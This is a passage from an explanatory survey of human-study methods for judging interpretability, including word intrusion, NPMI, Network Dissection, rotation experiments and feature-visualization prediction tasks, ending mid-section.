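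This supports the claim that nobody can determine interpretability from the model alone, at least with this measure. Someone who chose the best-fitting model to get the most readable topics would usually have chosen the one that people found hardest.

However, part of the gap may come from the task itself. Chang and colleagues point out that the correlated model produces closely related topics, so an intruder taken from one topic may almost fit another. This makes the intruder harder to spot even if the topic is coherent. Scores were also somewhat lower when the words had many dictionary senses (a correlation of −0.24).

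### From topics to word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that a model learns from the contexts in which a word appears, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Two widely used sets, GloVe and word2vec, have 300 numbers per word. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied word intrusion to word vectors in 2012, using each dimension of the vector in place of a topic. In the version that later studies used, participants see the four words with the highest values on a dimension, plus an intruder. The intruder ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top 10% on some other dimension.

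Ordinary word vectors do badly on this test. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) list the top words of one GloVe dimension as "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". They stress that the vectors still capture meaning, since words with similar meanings lie close together. But any rotation of the vectors would preserve that closeness, so it doesn't show whether the individual axes are readable.

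Sparse recoding is a way to find a more readable set of directions. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) rewrote each word vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, much as a sparse autoencoder does with a network's activations. GloVe's 300 numbers per word became 3,000, of which 91% were zero. Three judges each answered 100 word intrusion questions about the original vectors and 100 about the recoded ones, drawn from four sets of word vectors. Their average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and all three scored higher on the recoded vectors.

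Subramanian and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, called SPINE, that turns each vector into 1,000 values between 0 and 1, most of them near 0. Three online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The workers also judged vectors made with Faruqui and colleagues' method.

| Starting vectors | Original | Recoded with Faruqui and colleagues' method | Recoded with SPINE |
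|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The improvement with SPINE is large, and the original dimensions score barely above the chance level of 20%. But these scores are hard to reconcile with those in the earlier study, which were 57% for the original vectors and 71% for the recoded ones. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions with the most variation in each set, while Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 of the 1,000 recoded dimensions at random. The studies also differed in their judges, their starting vectors and the number of recoded dimensions. Comparisons within each study are informative, but the 71% in one can't be compared with the 68% in the other.

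A word intrusion score also depends on what people are shown about a dimension. *Word Equations* (2020) tested a method that labels each dimension with a word, and participants found significantly more intruders when they saw that label as a hint, although the dimensions were the same in both conditions.

Word intrusion has nevertheless become the de facto way to evaluate interpretability, according to *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024). It doesn't measure how useful a dimension is. Subramanian and colleagues found that using 2,000 or more dimensions made the vectors more interpretable but much worse at tasks such as classifying text. In the extreme case, each word would have its own dimension. They call such vectors highly interpretable, but word intrusion couldn't score them because each dimension would have only one top word.

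### An automatic score and the models it was tested on

Subramanian and colleagues could not run a human study for every setting of SPINE they tried, so they chose the settings with an automatic coherence score and tested the final vectors on people. The score came from *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, where Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) found that some automatic scores correlate with human performance on word intrusion and with human ratings, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. This is the second option in step 4 of the argument, a measure already tested on people.

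The most common score of this kind is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. It measures how much more often two words appear near each other in a large body of text than they would by chance:

NPMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −ln P(a, b)

Here P(a) is the share of short text windows that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both words. Suppose "doctor" and "patient" each appear in 1% of windows and together in 0.5%. The top of the fraction is ln(0.005/0.0001), about 3.91, and the bottom is about 5.30, so NPMI is 0.74. NPMI is 0 for words that appear together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 for words that always appear together, however rare they are. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

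Neural topic models, which use neural networks to learn topics, score well on such measures. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that claimed their new neural topic models produced more coherent topics. None of the 40 had systematically tested the topics on people.

To run the missing test, Hoyle and colleagues trained LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics per model. For each model they tried 164 settings and kept the version with the highest NPMI. At least 15 online workers judged each topic, either by word intrusion or by rating on a three-point scale how related its words were.

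By NPMI, D-VAE was clearly best and LDA clearly second. The human results were much closer together, with average intrusion scores from 0.7 to 0.8 and average ratings from 2.5 to 2.8. D-VAE scored highest on intrusion, while LDA scored highest on ratings.

NPMI correlated positively with human scores, at between 0.27 and 0.48, when it was computed with word counts from the full Wikipedia or *New York Times* collections. But it was unreliable for deciding which model is better, which is what developers use it for. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. When one set was significantly better by NPMI, there was no meaningful difference in human scores in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the texts and the task. Even the best automatic score they tried was wrong in this way about a fifth of the time.

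One reason is that automatic scores favour obscure topics. A D-VAE topic made of stock-market abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr" had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of only 1.6. An LDA topic about city government, with words such as "mayor", "officials" and "governor", had an NPMI of only 0.09, but every participant found the intruder. Participants said they knew most of the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE.

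Some of these failures may be due to participants' lack of knowledge. When Hoyle and colleagues dropped answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's scores rose substantially, though NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models. Another LDA topic included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker". Only 23% of participants found its intruder, but the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that evaluators must consider who the relevant readers are, since people who use topic models in their work usually know the documents' subject.

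### Why an earlier validation may not carry over

Lau and colleagues tested NPMI, a measure of how often words appear together, on topics from older models. They found that words which often appear together tended to make sense together. This may not hold for other models, because NPMI is less closely tied to human understanding than a whistle's frequency is to whether people can hear it. Neural models produced topics with rarer words, and some had NPMI values well above any in the original study.

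The new models could also score well on NPMI without helping a reader. Hoyle and colleagues note that many of them use word vectors, which are closely related mathematically to the word counts used to calculate NPMI. Developers who keep whichever version scores highest make the problem worse, because they will favour any flaw that raises the score.

It is less certain how much of the failure is due to the new models. Hoyle and colleagues calculate that the earlier studies, with eight participants per topic, were too small to detect realistic differences between models. Those studies also averaged the human scores, which hides disagreement between participants. The original validation may therefore have been weaker than it seemed. In either case, the remedy for a developer is to repeat the human test with enough people on models like the new one.

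Automatic coherence scores may also fail to match human judgments when the subject matter changes. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of topic model on articles from philosophy of science journals, and five philosophy students did the word intrusion task. Top2Vec had the highest automatic coherence but the lowest intrusion score, 0.69. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence but the highest intrusion score, 0.90. The uncertainty is large, but the participants had training in the subject, so unfamiliar words are a less likely explanation for the mismatch.

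Prouteau and colleagues also gave five other students eight words and asked whether they came from one topic or from two similar ones. Top2Vec did best on this task. A model's topics can be easy to tell apart even when people struggle to find an intruder in them, so the better model depends on which of these two qualities the user needs.

### Language models as judges of topics

Language models are a cheaper substitute for human participants, and researchers also use them to judge descriptions of network features. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) reports that when studies from 2023 and 2024 gave language models word intrusion and rating tasks on topics, the older automatic scores sometimes matched human judgments better than the language models' answers did.

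*ProxAnn* replaces the word puzzle with a task closer to how social scientists use topics. A person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic, names the category, and then rates how well seven more documents fit it. The topic scores well if these ratings agree with the topic model's figures for the documents. On this test, LDA did at least as well as two newer models, and NPMI had essentially no correlation with the human ranking of topics.

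The best language models agreed with the human participants about as well as a randomly chosen participant, but one small model did poorly. Agreement on individual documents did not guarantee a reliable ranking of topics. On Wikipedia articles, the best language model's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the human one, compared with 0.41 for a single person. On summaries of US legislation, the best model's correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a single person. The researchers had developed their prompts on the Wikipedia data, which may partly explain the model's lower correlation on legislation. They also warn that their language-model judge replaces only one person, while disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a poor topic.

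*Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found a related weakness in a simpler method, in which a language model rates a topic's coherence. The ratings did not reflect differences in how people interpreted and labelled the topics.

Replacing an old proxy with a new one can reverse a conclusion. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compared NPMI with a language model's coherence ratings for 90 topic models on each of three collections of text. The correlation was 0.55 on one collection, 0.23 on another and −0.34 on a set of legal texts, where topic models with higher NPMI scores tended to get lower ratings from the language model. Because both measures are automatic, these correlations can't show which is closer to human judgment.

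Language models can also produce the topics, so people are again judging a different set of topics. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a language-model method sorted people's chatbot conversations into topics, and human judges looked for an intruder among six short summaries instead of six words. They found it 93% to 98% of the time. The topics may be unusually coherent, but a summary also contains much more information than a single word. Scores this high also leave little room to detect improvements from later methods.

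## Network Dissection: matching units to human labels

Word intrusion needs new participants for every model. Image networks can have thousands of units, so researchers looked for a way to collect human judgments once and reuse them on any network. Network Dissection does this by comparing where a unit is active in an image with regions people have already labelled. Several of its developers had first tried asking people directly.

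### Asking people what a unit detects

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. It used the design of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For each unit, a worker on Mechanical Turk saw the 60 images that activated the unit most, with only the regions that caused the activation visible. The worker named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Three of the images on screen were deliberate misfits, which workers had to mark before they could submit.

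A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. If a worker writes "lamp" and rejects 9 of the unit's 60 images, the precision is 51/60, or 85%. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional layer, many units responded to objects, although the training labels named only scenes. Fifteen responded to buildings, and six responded to lamps, each to a different kind. But 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues suggest that the network had not finished learning, or that it also represents scenes by textures and parts.

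Precision says nothing about images outside the top 60. A unit could have a precision of 100% for lamps and still ignore most lamps.

### Measuring overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' descriptions with a dataset called Broden, which merges several collections of labelled images. It has 1,197 labels, each an English word for a scene, object, part, material, texture or colour. Most labels apply to particular pixels, while textures and scenes apply to whole images. The method tests one unit at a time:

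1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compute how well the marked pixels overlap with the pixels that carry each label.
5. Give the unit the label with the highest overlap, and count it as a detector if the overlap is above 0.04.

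The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels that are both active and labelled) / (pixels that are active, labelled or both)

Both counts are totals over many images. (For each label, the totals include only images with some label of the same type.) Suppose there are four images of 50 by 50 pixels, 10,000 pixels in all, so that the unit is active on 50 of them:

| Image | Active pixels | "Lamp" pixels | Both |
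|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 35 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 30 |

The union is 50 + 100 − 30 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 30/120 = 0.25. The false alarm in image 3 and the missed lamp in image 4 both lower it. In practice 0.25 is high. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out bus and aeroplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25 as especially good.

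The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. In the example, the unit would pass with only 6 of its 50 active pixels on lamps, since 6/144 is about 0.042. That is still 12 times the number expected by chance, because lamps cover only 1% of the pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

The fixed threshold can also make a good detector fail. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label. If one colour covered more than an eighth of all pixels, a unit active only on that colour would score below 0.04, because it would mark 0.5% of all pixels.

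A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different labels its units detect, so fifteen units that all detect buildings would count once.

### Checking the labels on people

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on units from an AlexNet trained on scenes. They showed online raters 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, along with a word or phrase, and asked whether the description fit most of the regions. Some descriptions came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units earlier. The raters did not know which were which.

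| Convolutional layer | Units with a valid human description | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels come closest to the human ones in the last layer, but results there differ by type of unit. For object units, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human phrases, while for texture units they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human phrases. Some automatic labels described the same pattern as the human phrase in different terms, such as "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

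This makes Network Dissection a proxy measure with a partial human check. The percentages cover only units that people could describe, which leaves out 62 of the 256 units in the last layer, so they don't measure how often the method labels a unit that people find meaningless. The raters also saw only the most active regions, so their judgments have the same limitation as precision.

### Detectors that miss most of their objects

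Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked beyond the strongest activations. Of the 60 images that most activated one unit in AlexNet, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so the unit seemed to be an excellent monarch detector. But those 59 were under 5% of the 1,241 monarch images that the network classified correctly, and another 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all. When the activation threshold was low enough to include most of the monarch images, over 99% of the images above it showed something else.

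Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did, but none reached a precision of 75%, and one had a precision of zero. These results do not contradict the reported overlaps, because Gale and colleagues did not rerun Network Dissection and scored whole photographs instead of pixels. However, someone told that one of these units is a "bus detector" would probably expect, wrongly, that it responds to most buses and to little else.

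The same study showed people 100 synthetic images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4.3% of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Bau and colleagues' raters had accepted human descriptions for 76% of units in that layer. The two networks had different training data, but the studies also differed in what people saw and were asked. Gale and colleagues used synthetic images and did not count colours, shapes or textures.

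### Rotating the representation

Network Dissection made it possible to test whether individual units are more interpretable than other directions in a network's representation. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. If that were right, rotating a representation would change which concepts its axes match without changing the number of concepts matched.

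Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, so that each new axis mixed many units. When they ran Network Dissection on the new axes, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and found fewer detectors as α increased.

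As in the four-pixel network, the rotation loses no information, so a network that first reverses it makes the same predictions. A network can also learn from the rotated input almost as accurately without being given the reverse rotation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on this network and on one trained to classify objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

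At least as Network Dissection measures it, interpretability is a property of a representation in a particular basis. Neither accuracy nor the distances between inputs can measure it, because rotating the basis preserves both while removing most of the detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also significantly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, although it slightly raised accuracy, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

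For some rotated axes, the images that activated them most still looked consistent. One axis seemed to detect heads, but across the whole dataset it overlapped less with labelled heads than the best single unit did. A person who saw only the top images could have judged the two equally interpretable.

The experiment compared units with random directions, so it can't show that the units are the best basis available. It also didn't involve people interpreting the rotated axes, though Colin and colleagues later compared units with dictionary elements in a study with human participants.

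### Why units would match human categories

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that the same axes recur in independently trained networks from the claim that the axes match properties people recognise. Researchers can test the first claim without referring to human concepts.

Good evidence supports the first claim in image networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that units in separately trained networks match one another better than rotated axes do, even when the networks have different designs or training images. One likely cause is the activation function, the unit-by-unit operation that makes a basis privileged. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested networks whose activation function acted along axes other than the units, and found that the representations lined up with those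 axes instead.

Language models are a harder case, because the residual stream, the main list of activations that passes from layer to layer, has no such function. De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual stream of 12 models. They matched each unit in one model to the best-correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 comparisons. The original axes also did better, on average, at matching linguistic properties such as correct grammar and the pleasantness of a word's meaning. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better still, so a study of single units in the residual stream would miss much of what the models represent. De Varda and colleagues note that the original axes are much closer to the best rotation in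 image networks.

An image network's axes probably coincide with words such as "lamp" partly because people choose the training task. In the scene network, the number of units devoted to an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the best identifier, and at 0.54 with how common the object was. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network on scenes, a unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls.

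The rest of the answer may be how Network Dissection measures interpretability. It counts only matches with human labels, so it would not detect an axis that isolated something useful to the network that people have no word for.

### Patterns that nobody labelled

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. A low score therefore doesn't show that people can't interpret the unit. A fixed list of concepts can also give a unit a wrong label with a high score. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used a dataset of everyday scenes to apply a later version of the method to a network that identifies bird species. One of the best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328.

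One response is to use free text as labels. MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), learned to describe units from examples written by people. For a unit that a person described as "heads and balloons", it wrote "Faces of things". According to *DeViL* (2023), MILAN's training data contained over 50,000 human descriptions of the regions that most activate units. *CoSy* (2024) points out that needing this special dataset limits MILAN's use on other tasks.

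La Rosa and Gilpin keep the overlap score but replace the human labelling of pixels. The user supplies any list of words, and a segmentation model marks where each one appears. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows but had been labelled "trade name" because the original list had no term for them. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, the method chose them and the overlap rose. In a study, 100 participants rated explanations of the bird network 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 1.51 for those based on everyday scenes.

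The choice of labeller still matters. On a dataset that allowed both human and automatic labelling, the two shared only 56% of their labels for the highest activations. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". In other cases, the images shared a visible pattern that the list of concepts did not include.

The newest method, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), searches for labels beyond its starting list of 1,000 image category names. In each round, a language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator generates pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, LINE gives the unit the label with the highest score. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". On average,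 25% of units received a label from outside the starting list.

Showing that a labeled concept strongly activates a unit is a weak test of the label, as the butterfly unit illustrates. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that several common scores, including those that consider only highly activating inputs, fail basic sanity checks. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also used a second model to rate how well each label fits each image in a dataset, and compared these ratings with the unit's activations. The average correlation was only about 0.05, the highest of the four methods they tested. Their main evaluation relies on computed scores and edited images, so it doesn't show whether people would find the new labels more accurate.

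An open vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that the search will find the right words. LINE did poorly on a unit associated with graduation clothing. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this partly to the starting labels, none of which were related to such clothing, and partly to the unit being hard to describe.

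## Predicting what activates a unit: experiments with images

Network Dissection can find only the concepts that someone has put on its list. Borowski and colleagues used no labels. They showed people images that activate a unit and asked them to predict which new photograph would also activate it. This question has a correct answer even if nobody can name what the unit detects.

### One trial

The participant sees two photographs, called the query images, in the middle of a screen. Nine images on the right activate one unit of InceptionV1 strongly, and nine on the left activate it least. These reference images are either all feature visualizations, made with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's method, or all photographs. One query image also activates the unit strongly, and the other activates it very little. The participant chooses one by clicking on a number beneath it, from 1 (not confident)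 to 3 (very confident), and then learns which was right. There is no time limit.

Suppose the images on the right show oranges, wheels and coins, those on the left show fences and bookshelves, and the query images are a clock face and a ladder. Someone who concludes that the unit responds to round things will choose the clock. Participants with no background in machine learning could do this. Instead of mentioning activations, the experimenter told them that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would be another favourite.

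Researchers take correct predictions as evidence that a participant understands a unit, because the participant has to apply an idea about the unit to a new case. A wrong idea will sometimes give a wrong answer. But a participant can also be right for a reason that has little to do with the unit, which weakens the inference.

### Photographs and synthetic images

In Experiment I, ten people who knew convolutional networks answered questions about 45 units. Without reference images, they scored close to chance (50%). Experiment II had 23 participants and 80 units, and also varied how many reference images people saw.

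| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with feature visualizations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| II | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| II | One strongest | 65% | 73% |

Feature visualizations clearly help, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a simple baseline, help more. When people answered correctly in Experiment I, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. Under the same layout, the score for feature visualizations fell by ten points between the two experiments, which used different units and participants with mostly different levels of experience, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The ranking is more secure, because it held in all four layouts of Experiment II and Zimmermann and colleagues found it again online, where 130 crowd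 workers per condition scored 84% with photographs and 65% with feature visualizations.

One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage because the query images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to explain how a network handles natural images. They add that supporters of feature visualization consider its independence from natural images a strength, because it is supposed to isolate what a unit is sensitive to.

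The synthetic images helped people less than the photographs did, even though they activated the units about ten times as strongly. It took an experiment on people to show this, because the synthetic images were the better examples judged by activation alone. This is good evidence for step 3 of the argument, that nobody can tell from the network alone what people will understand. Weakening the synthetic images doesn't solve the problem, because when Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation at the activation level of the photographs, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features.

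Participants' accuracy on a single unit could depend heavily on the type of image they saw. For one unit, only four of the ten participants were right with feature visualizations, but nine were right with photographs. For another, it was the reverse. Ten answers per unit is a small sample, but it would be odd to call either unit simply interpretable or uninterpretable on this evidence, because each score describes the unit together with the images people saw.

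Published examples of feature visualizations are often hand-picked, so most units may be much harder to interpret. Nine of the units in Experiment I had been selected for interpretability. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, so hand-picking seems to make the method look a little better than it is. The difference was significant when the two kinds of image were combined (p = 0.035), but not for either kind separately.

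### Experts and lay people

Experiment II had 10 expert participants, who were at least familiar with convolutional networks, and 13 lay participants. Both groups did better with photographs, and their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), although Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better. Later researchers could therefore recruit crowd workers, which made much larger studies affordable.

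A study of 23 people would miss a modest difference, so the result does not show that the two groups are equal. It also tested only knowledge of how convolutional networks work, which is of little use when the task is to compare pictures. Knowledge of the subject matter might help more, as it did in word intrusion. If a unit in a medical network responded to one type of cell, a pathologist might see what its images had in common while a crowd worker saw only purple blobs.

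Participants' ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images were varied far more than their accuracy, even though the three units they rated all came from the hand-picked set. In Experiment II, participants gave the ratings again at the end, and the average had risen significantly for only one of the three units. In interviews, a few participants called the synthetic images exhausting, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought. The researchers were often surprised by participants' correct answers and did not know how participants had reached them. A participant who predicts correctly without being able to say why has learned something about the unit, but it may not be something an engineer could write down or pass on.

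### Which patch matters

A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so nine photographs of dogs can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued that synthetic images can, because the optimisation adds only what raises the activation. Borowski and colleagues' task doesn't test this claim, because when the query image shows a whole dog, participants would make the same choice under either explanation.

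Zimmermann and colleagues designed their patch task to test causal understanding of a unit. They placed a patch on each of two copies of a strongly activating photograph, in one copy where it lowered the activation most and in the other where it left the activation highest. The second copy was the correct choice. Because both copies come from the same photograph, people can't find the answer from its general resemblance to the reference images. They have to know which part of the photograph matters, as a causal understanding of the unit should allow them to.

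The study involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, the first two authors. It covered 18 units in nine layers of InceptionV1. Each worker saw one kind of reference image, and 50 workers in each group passed all the attention and effort checks.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 68% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
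| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Every kind of reference image helped significantly, by 6 to 8 percentage points, and no kind was significantly better than another. Feature visualizations did not have the advantage that their supporters had claimed for this very task. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, since the experts had designed the experiment and scored only slightly higher. (They also saw the same query images several times, which may have helped them.)

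Among crowd workers, photographs were 19 points ahead in the repeat of Borowski and colleagues' task but had no lead in this study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used somewhat different units, but it suggests that much of the benefit of photographs comes from helping people recognise similar photographs, which falls short of knowing what the unit responds to.

### How far common sense goes

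To see how far the hints in the photographs could take a person, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the scores of four simple strategies that use no information about the unit:

| Strategy | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choose the copy whose patch is further from the centre | 49% |
| Choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Choose the copy whose patch covers the plainer area, such as sky | 63% |
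| Choose the copy whose patch covers the area people are less likely to look at | 61% |

The three authors who judged the main object could not clearly identify one in about a third of the trials, and the calculation assumed a guess in those. Even so, someone who always kept the main object visible would score within five points of the 68% achieved by the group with feature visualizations. Most of that 68% is therefore weak evidence of how well the group understood the units, and only the last few points can count as evidence that the visualizations helped.

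People who saw feature visualizations agreed with each other less often than people who saw no reference images at all. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14, compared with 0.28 for people who saw no reference images and 0.33 for those who saw photographs. The visualizations seem to have given people different ideas about the same unit. The answers of people who saw photographs agreed most with the fourth strategy, with a kappa of 0.40, so these people may have relied heavily on whatever stood out in the picture.

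Workers' accuracy also varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. They did well on a unit that apparently responds to yellow and black, colors that were easy to see in both the reference and the query images. On most units they were near or just above chance, and on one they were clearly below it. They tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. The size of the patches limits how precise the test can be. Each was 40% as wide as the picture, so in a close-up of a dog, a patch over the eyes would also cover much of the face.

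### Newer visualization methods

These results concern one method from 2017 on one network. The method works less well on deeper networks, where its images fill up with fine, repetitive patterns. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, by Fel, Boissin and colleagues, proposes a remedy called MACO. It treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall:

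image = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. Earlier methods adjusted both r and φ. MACO fixes r at its average over real photographs and changes only φ to raise the activation, so the image can't contain more fine detail than a typical photograph. This choice draws on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase.

Fel and colleagues used the patch task to test MACO on people. They analysed the answers of 174 of the 191 participants, leaving out those who scored significantly below chance. Each person answered 57 questions, on 19 categories in each of three networks. People who saw visualizations made with the 2017 method did not do significantly better than a group who saw none. Compared with that group, the odds of a correct answer were about 2 times as high with one version of MACO and 2.5 times as high with the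 other. Doubling the odds would take someone from being right 60% of the time to 75%.

The units in this study came from the output layer, where each stands for a category such as broccoli or peacock. A participant who recognises broccoli in the synthetic image only has to choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible. MACO evidently makes such categories easier to recognise. The study did not test whether it also helps people work out what an unfamiliar unit in the middle of a network responds to, which is a harder question. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) retells the study, doubts that single neurons are the right thing to test, and suggests repeating it with meaningful directions.

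The study's pilot, with 42 participants, shows how sensitive the task is to patch placement. Fel and colleagues placed the patches by Zimmermann and colleagues' rule, and participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time on average, because one of the patches often covered only background. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

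This matters for the scores of a more recent method, *VITAL* (2025), which builds images whose effects throughout the network match those of real image patches that activate the unit. In a study of 42 people that followed the same protocol and included nine units from inside a network, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. The published scores cover only visualization methods. They don't include a group that saw no visualizations, so we can't tell how much of the 87% came from the hints in the photographs. They also don't show whether people would have done just as well with the real patches that VITAL imitates.

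### When feature visualizations mislead

A clear picture can still give a false idea of the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything while leaving its behaviour on photographs essentially unchanged. Few networks will have been tampered with in this way, so they also looked for problems in an ordinary network.

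Geirhos and colleagues used the output units of InceptionV1, whose meaning is known. If the feature visualization for "cat", a synthetic image, shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to the synthetic cat. It rose only in the last third. The synthetic image does activate the cat unit, but apparently through different units in the earlier layers than a photograph does.

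They also proved a limit on what any such image can establish. Take a picture with just two pixels, x and y, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units:

A = 0.9x + 0.1y  and  B = 0.1x + 0.9y

Units A and B both have their maximum activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their minimum, 0, when both are black. A perfect feature visualization would therefore show the same two pictures for each unit. But when only the first pixel is white, A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 0.1, so someone who had seen only those two pictures couldn't say whether a unit's activation would be high or low in this case.

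Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds for neural networks in general. Given only a unit's extremes, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error for a new input is the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, which can be wrong by half the range. Reducing that worst-case error requires strong extra knowledge about the unit, such as knowing that its activation changes very slowly as the input changes.

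The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may seldom come close to it. People in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did predict activations from extreme images, probably because real units respond to patterns that people can extend to new photographs. But the theorem means they cannot be certain that they have extended the pattern correctly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses about a unit and other methods to confirm them. They also recommend looking at real photographs alongside the visualizations, but the photographs in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly are extremes too, so much the same caution applies.

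### Extreme images and matching by eye

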